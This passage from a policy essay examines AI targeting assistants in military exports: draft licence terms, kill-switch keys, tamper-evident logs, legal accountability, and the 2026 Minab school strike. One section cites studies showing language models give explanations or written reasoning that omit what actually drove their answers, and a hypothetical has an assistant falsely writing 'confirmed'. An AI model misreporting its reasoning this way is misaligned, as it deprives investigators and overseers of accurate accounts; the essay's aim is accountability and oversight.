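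The harm a suspension could cause depends on which function stops. If the assistant suddenly stopped warning staff about clinics near their targets, civilians could die. If it stopped ranking trucks, the target staff would go back to their old method and review fewer trucks. A supplier should therefore be able to suspend ranking without affecting summaries or warnings, and the recipient has to keep its staff able to work without the ranking. Some danger would remain, because an army under heavy attack could lose soldiers or territory if it found targets more slowly.

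### If the buyer goes elsewhere

Suppliers often argue that refusing a sale achieves nothing. A rejected customer can download an open-weight model the same day, and many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The exporting state would then have no audits, no test results and no influence, and its ally might depend on a rival's technology. The argument has some basis, since the Pentagon found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms, and the Israeli unit reportedly had a new host in mind within weeks.

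But a model is only part of the assistant. The recipient would still have to connect it to the report database, test it in its own language and train its analysts. A headquarters with few engineers might take a year to do this or give up. The result might also be less accurate than the supplier's product. That would be a reason to sell if the customer would use either tool carefully, but a poor reason if it would use the better tool to attack more people unlawfully.

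A conditional sale does less harm than refusal only if c > 1 − s, where c is the share of harm the contract terms prevent and s is the chance that a rejected customer would find an equally harmful substitute. Suppose an unconditional sale would cause 100 units of harm and s is 70 percent. Refusal then leaves an expected harm of 70. If the terms prevent 20 percent of the harm, the sale causes 80 and refusal is better, but if they prevent 40 percent, the sale causes 60 and is better than refusal.

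Nobody can measure either number precisely, but the formula helps identify a common mistake, which is to claim that a supplier's conditions make it a safer choice than a Chinese model and then sell on terms that nobody can enforce. In that case c is close to zero, and the sale does more harm than refusal unless a substitute is certain or would be worse. The argument also concerns only total harm, whereas Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, where it applies, prohibits certain transfers even if a competitor would make them instead.

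### Draft terms for the example sale

The terms below assume that the assistant stays on the recipient's servers and that the exporting state makes clauses 1 to 6 conditions of the licence. The limit of 108 comes from the earlier calculation for 12 analysts and should change if an exercise with the recipient's staff gives a different figure.

1. **Permitted use.** The headquarters may use the assistant to summarise reports and draft courses of action. It may rank objects for attack only after the exporting state has approved the update and the recipient has completed its legal review. It may not rank people.
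2. **Pace and conditions.** Staff may process at most 108 nominations a shift, and two analysts must check each one separately. They may not rank targets from night images until tests cover them.
3. **Applicable law.** The recipient will follow the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, even where its national law permits more.
4. **Copies and access.** Only named staff at the headquarters may use the assistant. Nobody may copy or retrain the weights, or open an account for the police or the interior ministry.
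5. **Updates.** The supplier will give the recipient and the exporting state 60 days' notice of any new model or function. The recipient will test it before use and keep the previous version for six months in case the new one fails.
6. **Audits.** Inspectors from the exporting state may examine logs, accounts and servers twice a year, and within ten days of a credible report that a strike involving the assistant killed civilians. The recipient may test the assistant for hidden connections at any time.
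7. **Questions.** Each side will name an officer to handle questions about use and will answer within five working days. A question does not suspend any service.
8. **Suspension.** The ranking function needs a new key every 90 days. The supplier must withhold the key if the exporting state finds a breach of clauses 1 to 4 or the recipient refuses an audit. Summaries and warnings about civilians will continue to work.
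9. **Deposit.** A bank will hold 10 percent of the price for three years and pay it to the exporting state's fund for civilian victims if an arbitrator confirms a serious breach.

The ban on ranking people goes further than the licensing rules require. The supplier's tests covered trucks, and mistakes about people are harder to see in an image. A recipient that wants to rank people should have to request that function separately, and the function should have its own tests.

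The 90-day key is a compromise between control and safety. The supplier cannot cut off the ranking during an operation, but a recipient that broke the rules the day after a renewal could keep using it for almost three months. A 30-day key would shorten that period but make the headquarters more dependent on regular deliveries from abroad. The parties could let the exporting state issue an emergency key to a recipient at war, so that a damaged network or a bankrupt supplier does not disable the ranking.

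Clause 4 will be the hardest to enforce. An analyst can copy the weights to a portable drive, and an inspector who visits twice a year may never learn of it. If the supplier gives each customer slightly different weights, it can trace a stolen copy, but only if the copy is found. The supplier also cannot prove at the end of the contract that the recipient has deleted everything. If the exporting state would not accept this recipient holding the model permanently and without supervision, it should allow only remote access or refuse the sale.

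## Keeping records, investigating harm and assigning responsibility

Clause 6 of the draft terms lets inspectors examine the recipient's logs within ten days of a credible report that a strike killed civilians, but it does not specify what the logs must contain. If they list only who logged in and when, inspectors cannot work out why the strike happened. The US military almost certainly had much better records than that of its strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but it did not let outsiders see them.

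### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that was once part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other country in the war seems to have. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren, while Iranian state media report 168 children and 14 adults killed. In July, the facts still missing included the number of munitions and the full names of the dead, according to an Associated Press article in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026).

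A US official told the Associated Press that the American military had evidence almost at once that something had hit the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that by 11 March the military had preliminarily found that its own forces fired the missile. That month Admiral Cooper of US Central Command ordered a "15-6" investigation under an officer from outside his command. Al-Monitor (2026) describes this as an administrative inquiry that usually includes sworn statements and can lead to disciplinary action.

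The investigator submitted the findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that an official later blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Pentagon had published none of the findings by mid-September, which those failures don't explain, though they may justify a long inquiry. President Trump gave conflicting accounts. He first blamed Iran, then said in June that nobody had hit the school on purpose and that he didn't think the United States had done it.

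On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission of independent experts reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The mission asked American officials for information and a meeting but received no reply, according to Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026).

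### What the public knows about AI's role

No published evidence establishes that a language model selected the school. In March, Central Command cited the investigation in declining to say whether AI had played any part, according to an earlier article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude was reportedly suggesting targets inside Maven that day, and the school may or may not have been among them.

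Journalists have uncovered more ordinary failures. Just Security describes the preliminary explanation as an out-of-date target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with intelligence on possible targets. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because their systems were not connected. Three people told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings from the target-development software to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

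If these reports are correct, AI could still have contributed in several ways. If the database listed the building as a naval base, a model might have ranked it highly, as any careful analyst would have from the same entry. A long list of ranked targets might have left staff too little time to deal with the warnings. Or the target may have come from an older list that no language model processed. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and nobody can choose the right one without the records.

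Better software might also have saved the school by finding the analyst's note. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That makes sense if staff had missed the note, but it would help much less if they had seen the warnings and dismissed them.

### What the record should contain

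The table lists what a headquarters would have to save for each nomination and compares it with what was public about Minab by autumn 2026.

| What to save | Why an investigator needs it | Public information about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | An update may have changed the ranking | Claude was reportedly in use inside Maven, version unknown |
| Instructions to the model and the user's question | A leading question can produce a reassuring answer | None |
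| Sources the model retrieved, with their dates | Old or missing reports can explain an error | An outdated target code and a missed note |
| The model's output and any warnings | Staff may have acted on a false sentence or ignored a true one | Warnings to recheck, according to CNN's sources |
| Changes people made | The error may have come from a person | None |
| Who reviewed the file and what they opened | A signature does not prove that anyone looked at the image | Nobody has named who failed to verify the data |
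| Time spent on each review | Very short reviews suggest automatic approval | None |
| Who gave final approval, and on what grounds | This person made the decision to attack | None for this target |

The headquarters should save copies of the sources, not just links, because the linked files may have changed by the time investigators open them. It should also log searches that found nothing. If the assistant searched for clinics within 500 metres and found none, investigators need to know which register it used and how old that register was.

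Software can record nearly all of this automatically. Military staff may object that they have no time for more paperwork in a war, but they would need to type only their reasons for approving or refusing a target. With a limit of 108 nominations a shift and three shifts a day, the headquarters would save at most 324 records a day. At 20 megabytes each, including images, that is about 6.5 gigabytes a day, or 2.4 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

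A recipient could also alter its logs after a strike. Engineers can make this detectable with a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match from that point on. If the recipient's headquarters sends the latest hash to the exporting state every night, it cannot later rebuild the chain of hashes without detection. The exporting state learns nothing about the targets, because nobody can reconstruct a long secret file from its hash. This method does not reveal whether an entry was true when it was logged, or whether staff used a second, unlogged copy of the model.

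### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

If an investigator asked the assistant why it ranked a truck first, it would write a clear answer, but that answer might not describe what produced the ranking. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

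Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is better evidence than an explanation requested a month later. It can still omit the real cause of the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints in test questions for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, but a supplier would find it hard to guarantee that a newer model's written reasoning always includes the real cause. IAPS recommends that the Pentagon keep these reasoning traces, buy systems whose traces are faithful and make suppliers declare any limits. The headquarters should save the traces, and investigators should treat them like a witness's statement and check them against other evidence.

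Running the model again has a different weakness, because the second answer may not match the first. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences can still change a word. These differences arise because the order in which a computer adds long lists of numbers may depend on how many other requests it is handling. In 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. The new answer will differ even more if the headquarters has updated the model or added new reports since the strike.

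Replays are still useful if investigators run many of them on the saved version and sources. If the assistant writes "confirmed" in 150 of 200 replays, the original error was a common one, and proper testing should have found it. Investigators can also remove one source at a time. If the claim rarely appears once an old patrol report is removed, that report probably caused it, even if the assistant gave a different reason.

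### Who should see the records

A full record of a target nomination contains intercepted messages, informants' reports and details of the software's weaknesses. An enemy who learned that the software often fails at night would move at night. Some secrecy is therefore justified, but different people need access to different parts of the record.

| Who | What they should see | What the recipient may withhold |
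|---|---|---|
| Commander | Every record, plus daily figures on review times, refusals and ignored warnings | Nothing from this headquarters |
| Investigator | Every original record, and the staff who made it | Nothing relevant to the strike |
| Exporting state | Logs on site through cleared inspectors, hashes, and findings on each civilian death | Copies of raw intelligence |
| Supplier | Enough input and output to reproduce a fault, without names and places | Target files |
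| Legislatures of both states | Yearly totals of nominations, refusals, deaths and breaches, with single cases in closed session | Informants' identities |
| Public and victims' families | Which functions are in use, how many civilians died, and an edited report on each strike | Conditions in which the tool fails |

The United States has published this kind of report during a war before. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. Less than seven months later, Central Command released an edited report of more than 3,000 pages and said it had disciplined 16 people. The report concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Critics disputed this conclusion, and the published evidence allowed them to do so in detail. The Jerusalem Post reported that, in the Minab case, former officials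 told the BBC it was unusual for the Pentagon to release so little after several weeks.

Some officers fear that staff will hide their mistakes if every statement can end up in a newspaper or a trial. The US Air Force deals with this by holding two inquiries after a plane crash. One collects confidential statements to prevent another crash, and the other gathers its own evidence for a public report. A headquarters could do the same after a wrongful strike. The AI tool's automatic logs should go to both, since nobody had to volunteer them.

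### Who has the capacity to investigate

The investigators with access to the Minab records belonged to the military that fired the missile, while independent investigators worked from outside evidence. The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). It called on both countries to compensate victims and said that all parties should have allegations independently investigated (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), but it cannot make either country do so.

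Before the war, the Pentagon had also cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress created to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians, to nine staff. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office and later criticised "stupid rules of engagement". By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme, according to an NPR report that Lotz cites.

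The cuts do not fully explain the strike, because the outdated entry was older than they were and a full staff might not have checked this building either. But nine people cannot review many of the hundreds of targets that American forces were hitting each day. Logs record what staff believed about a building, so someone still has to find out who was inside it. The licensing officer in the example sale should therefore ask how many trained investigators the recipient has, whether they report to someone outside the chain of command, and whether they can visit strike sites or interview survivors by telephone.

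### The operator and the commander

The person who reviews a nomination can be guilty of a war crime only with a guilty state of mind, which courts define differently. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for grave attacks on civilians, and the judges in the Galić case held that this includes recklessness (knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway) but not mere negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires more than recklessness. The accused must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

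Suppose an analyst knows that one in ten night nominations is wrong and approves one without opening the image. A court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt might convict. A court applying the stricter test probably could not, because the analyst believed the target was military. Military discipline can still deal with some such cases, since many forces punish careless failures of duty that are not war crimes.

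The UN mission applied the recklessness standard to Minab, writing that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", AsiaOne reports. It also called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com. This finding is about a state, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person knew. If an officer saw a warning about this building and dismissed it, that would be strong evidence. If the software displayed the same warning for hundreds of targets, dismissing it would reveal much less about the officer's thinking.

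The mission's classification of the crime is also open to question. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack, which usually means one not aimed at a specific military objective. But by the mission's own account, American forces aimed at a specific building that they wrongly believed to be military, which looks more like a failure to take precautions. The lawyer Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Even on a cautious reading, though, the strike may have broken the law without being a crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions and that the preliminary findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

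Commanders are responsible for attacks they order. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders are also responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, but it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. That may not have happened, because a language model cannot commit a crime and 12 tired analysts may each have been slightly careless without any of them being reckless.

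In that situation, the commander's own decisions matter more. If an exercise has shown that staff miss most errors when they review a thousand nominations a shift, a commander who orders them to work at that pace has personally taken a known risk. The order and the exercise results therefore belong in the record too.

### The recipient and the exporting state

A state is responsible when its forces break international law. Proof that a particular person had a guilty mind is needed only if the rule itself requires it. When a strike hits the wrong target, the usual test is whether the force did everything feasible to verify the target. If so, an honest mistake breaks no rule. Otherwise, the state owes full reparation, normally including compensation, and blaming the software is no defence.

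Human Rights Watch argues that if a force chooses an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for checks, it cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right when an attack can be delayed, such as one on an empty truck or a building. It is less fair to a force under fire that has minutes to find the artillery shelling it.

Victims often cannot enforce the duty to pay, because courts in other countries generally refuse to hear claims against a state for what its armed forces did in a war. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 in 1988, Iran was willing to take up the families' case and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

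The exporting state's responsibility depends largely on what it knew, because its duty not to assist violations is strictest once it knows of them. Its own files are therefore evidence, and officials should record in them the date they received each test result, audit and report of civilian deaths, and what they did next. A government that approved the ranking function in January and read about a wrongful strike in March greatly weakens its position if it approves an update in April without asking questions.

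### The supplier

Palantir's position is, in effect, that militaries are responsible for the decision. That fairly describes who can order a strike. It would also be odd to hold an engineer in another country responsible if a commander read an accurate report and attacked a clinic anyway.

But the supplier also makes decisions, long before the strike. It decides whether the assistant may write "confirmed" when three sources only hint at something, and whether a warning disappears after one click. It may also learn of a fault and fail to tell its customers. A commander cannot be responsible for a decision that the supplier made and did not disclose.

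Criminal law reaches company executives only in extreme cases. UN tribunals have convicted people of aiding a crime when they knew that their help would contribute to it and the help had a substantial effect. The International Criminal Court's statute requires that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The court can try people but not companies. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq chemicals that he knew were for making mustard gas. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal plan. The supplier of a reporting assistant with many lawful uses is in a very different position from van Anraat, unless it learns that the recipient is using the assistant to plan unlawful attacks and continues to service it.

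Victims have had little success with civil claims. Families of the passengers on Flight 655 also sued companies that had worked on the ship's combat system, but an American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Human Rights Watch relies instead on the UN Guiding Principles, which are not binding. For now, contract terms are the most practical way to make a supplier pay for a fault it hid.

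### Whether AI leaves a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could predict or control. Human Rights Watch now argues that military AI creates an accountability gap because opaque systems and secret contracts keep victims from getting a remedy.

The responsibility gap Matthias described is narrower for a decision-support tool than for a machine that acts alone, because people chose to use the tool, set the pace and approved the target. If the force did not take feasible precautions, the state is responsible even when no individual is. The remaining gap is mostly in criminal law, where many small failures can together cause a terrible strike without any one person being guilty of a crime.

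Armies struggled to assign responsibility for civilian deaths before they used AI. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after staff had watched a car for hours and misread what the driver was doing. A review found mistakes but no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. AI can make such cases more common by adding people to the chain of responsibility, some of them in companies abroad, and by letting everyone involved blame the software. It can also make these cases easier to investigate. Investigators can use a log to prove that an officer saw a warning at 21:13, which they could not do if the warning had been given in a conversation beside a map.

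IAPS's proposal to make one named person accountable for each engagement would help only if that person has real authority. A junior officer who signs for every target but cannot slow the queue would be a scapegoat. The named person should be able to refuse a target, demand another image and reduce the number of targets nominated.

### What campaigners and researchers want

Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards, including traceability, openness about how the systems work and whom they harm, and accessible ways for victims to seek redress. The campaign group Article 36 also wants a halt until new rules exist. Guyot and Moyes add that states should disclose which AI targeting functions they use, and that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems.

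IAPS would let the Pentagon keep using the tools under closer supervision, with logs that an auditor can follow and a mandatory legal review of each system. Its proposals are the most useful of the three for someone who has to design a record. But the records would mainly serve the military, and IAPS does not call for harm to be made public. After a case like Minab, investigators could answer most of their questions from the logs while the families still learned nothing. The openness that campaigners demand would help the families only if the headquarters had saved the right information.

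A state can adopt both without accepting a moratorium. In the example sale, the exporting state could add a tenth clause to the draft terms. It would require the recipient to save every item in the record for ten years, send the nightly hash, and publish an edited report within six months of any strike that killed civilians. A recipient that refuses to save the records should not get the ranking function. The decision is harder if the recipient agrees to save the records but refuses to publish a report. The officer could then accept a confidential report to both legislatures, if the enemy could really exploit a public one.

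### A wrongful strike in the example sale

Suppose the recipient accepts the tenth clause, and five months later a bomb kills nine harvest workers in a barn. The inspectors arrive within ten days, check the hashes and find these entries from one night shift.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | The commander orders staff to ignore the limit of 108 nominations |
| 18:20 | The military lawyer objects in writing that staff will miss civilians at this pace |
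| 21:10 | The assistant ranks the barn fourth: "two bridging vehicles inside, confirmed by satellite image" |
| 21:12 | A warning appears: night image, outside tested conditions |
| 21:13 | The first analyst dismisses the warning and approves after 48 seconds, without opening the image |
| 21:20 | The second analyst approves after 31 seconds |
| 21:50 | The validation board approves a batch of 20 targets in six minutes |
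| 22:05 | The commander approves the strike |
| 22:31 | A patrol reports workers sleeping in the barn, but no alert reaches the duty officer |
| 22:40 | The bomb hits |

Staff processed 864 nominations that night, eight times the limit. They had 4,320 minutes to check each nomination twice, an average of 2.5 minutes per check. When the inspectors ran the saved request 200 times, the assistant wrote "confirmed" in 148 runs. The number fell to 22 when they removed a three-day-old patrol report about tyre tracks. The assistant had cited the satellite image as its reason, but the image is too dark to show any vehicles, and the old report had more influence on the claim.

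The first analyst ignored a warning and did not use even the short time available. But the same warning had appeared on 410 nominations that night, so a disciplinary hearing seems more suitable than a war-crimes trial. The case against the commander is much stronger, because the lawyer had described the danger to civilians in writing before the commander approved the strike. A court could convict the commander if it accepts recklessness, but probably not if it requires intent, since the commander did not know that anyone was in the barn.

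Whatever happens to the commander, the recipient state broke the rule on precautions, because opening the image would have taken a minute and the barn was a fixed target. It therefore owes the families compensation. It also breached clause 2 twice, by exceeding the limit and by ranking a target from a night image.

The inspectors then examine their own government's conduct. An audit six weeks earlier had found 300 nominations in a single shift, which exceeded the limit. That breach should have stopped the supplier from renewing the key for the ranking function, but an official allowed the renewal. This probably does not make the exporting state responsible for assisting an unlawful attack, because the audit had not found an unlawful strike. It is still a serious licensing failure, and the legislature should question the minister about it.

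The alert was missing because the supplier's latest version of the assistant failed to match village names in the local spelling, and so did not connect the patrol's report with the barn. Another customer had complained about this two weeks earlier, and the supplier had planned to fix it in the next update without telling anyone else. On these facts, the supplier's executives are not war criminals, but the company could be liable for failing to warn the recipient. An arbitrator can use the log to confirm that the recipient breached clause 2, and release the deposit to the fund for civilian victims, before any court decides whether the commander committed a crime.
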